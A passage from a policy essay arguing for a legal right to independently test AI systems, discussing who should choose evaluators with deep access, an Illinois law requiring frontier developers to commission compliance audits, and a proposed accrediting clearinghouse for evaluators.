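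A legal right would reduce that pressure, because the company would no longer issue the invitations. It would also let people ask questions that the established organisations neglect, since most of them concentrate on catastrophic risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

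The case for limiting access to a small group is therefore strong for deep access, where security and experience matter most, but weak for ordinary testing. A Kenyan linguist can find that safeguards fail in Swahili without METR's budget, and protecting her from a lawsuit takes nothing away from METR.

It matters who chooses the small group that gets deep access. Illinois has left the choice to companies. From January 2028, a state law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A September 2026 memo published by the Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, help fund them and assign them to audits. Assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing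 lenient ones, but the clearinghouse would need funding that companies couldn't threaten to withdraw.
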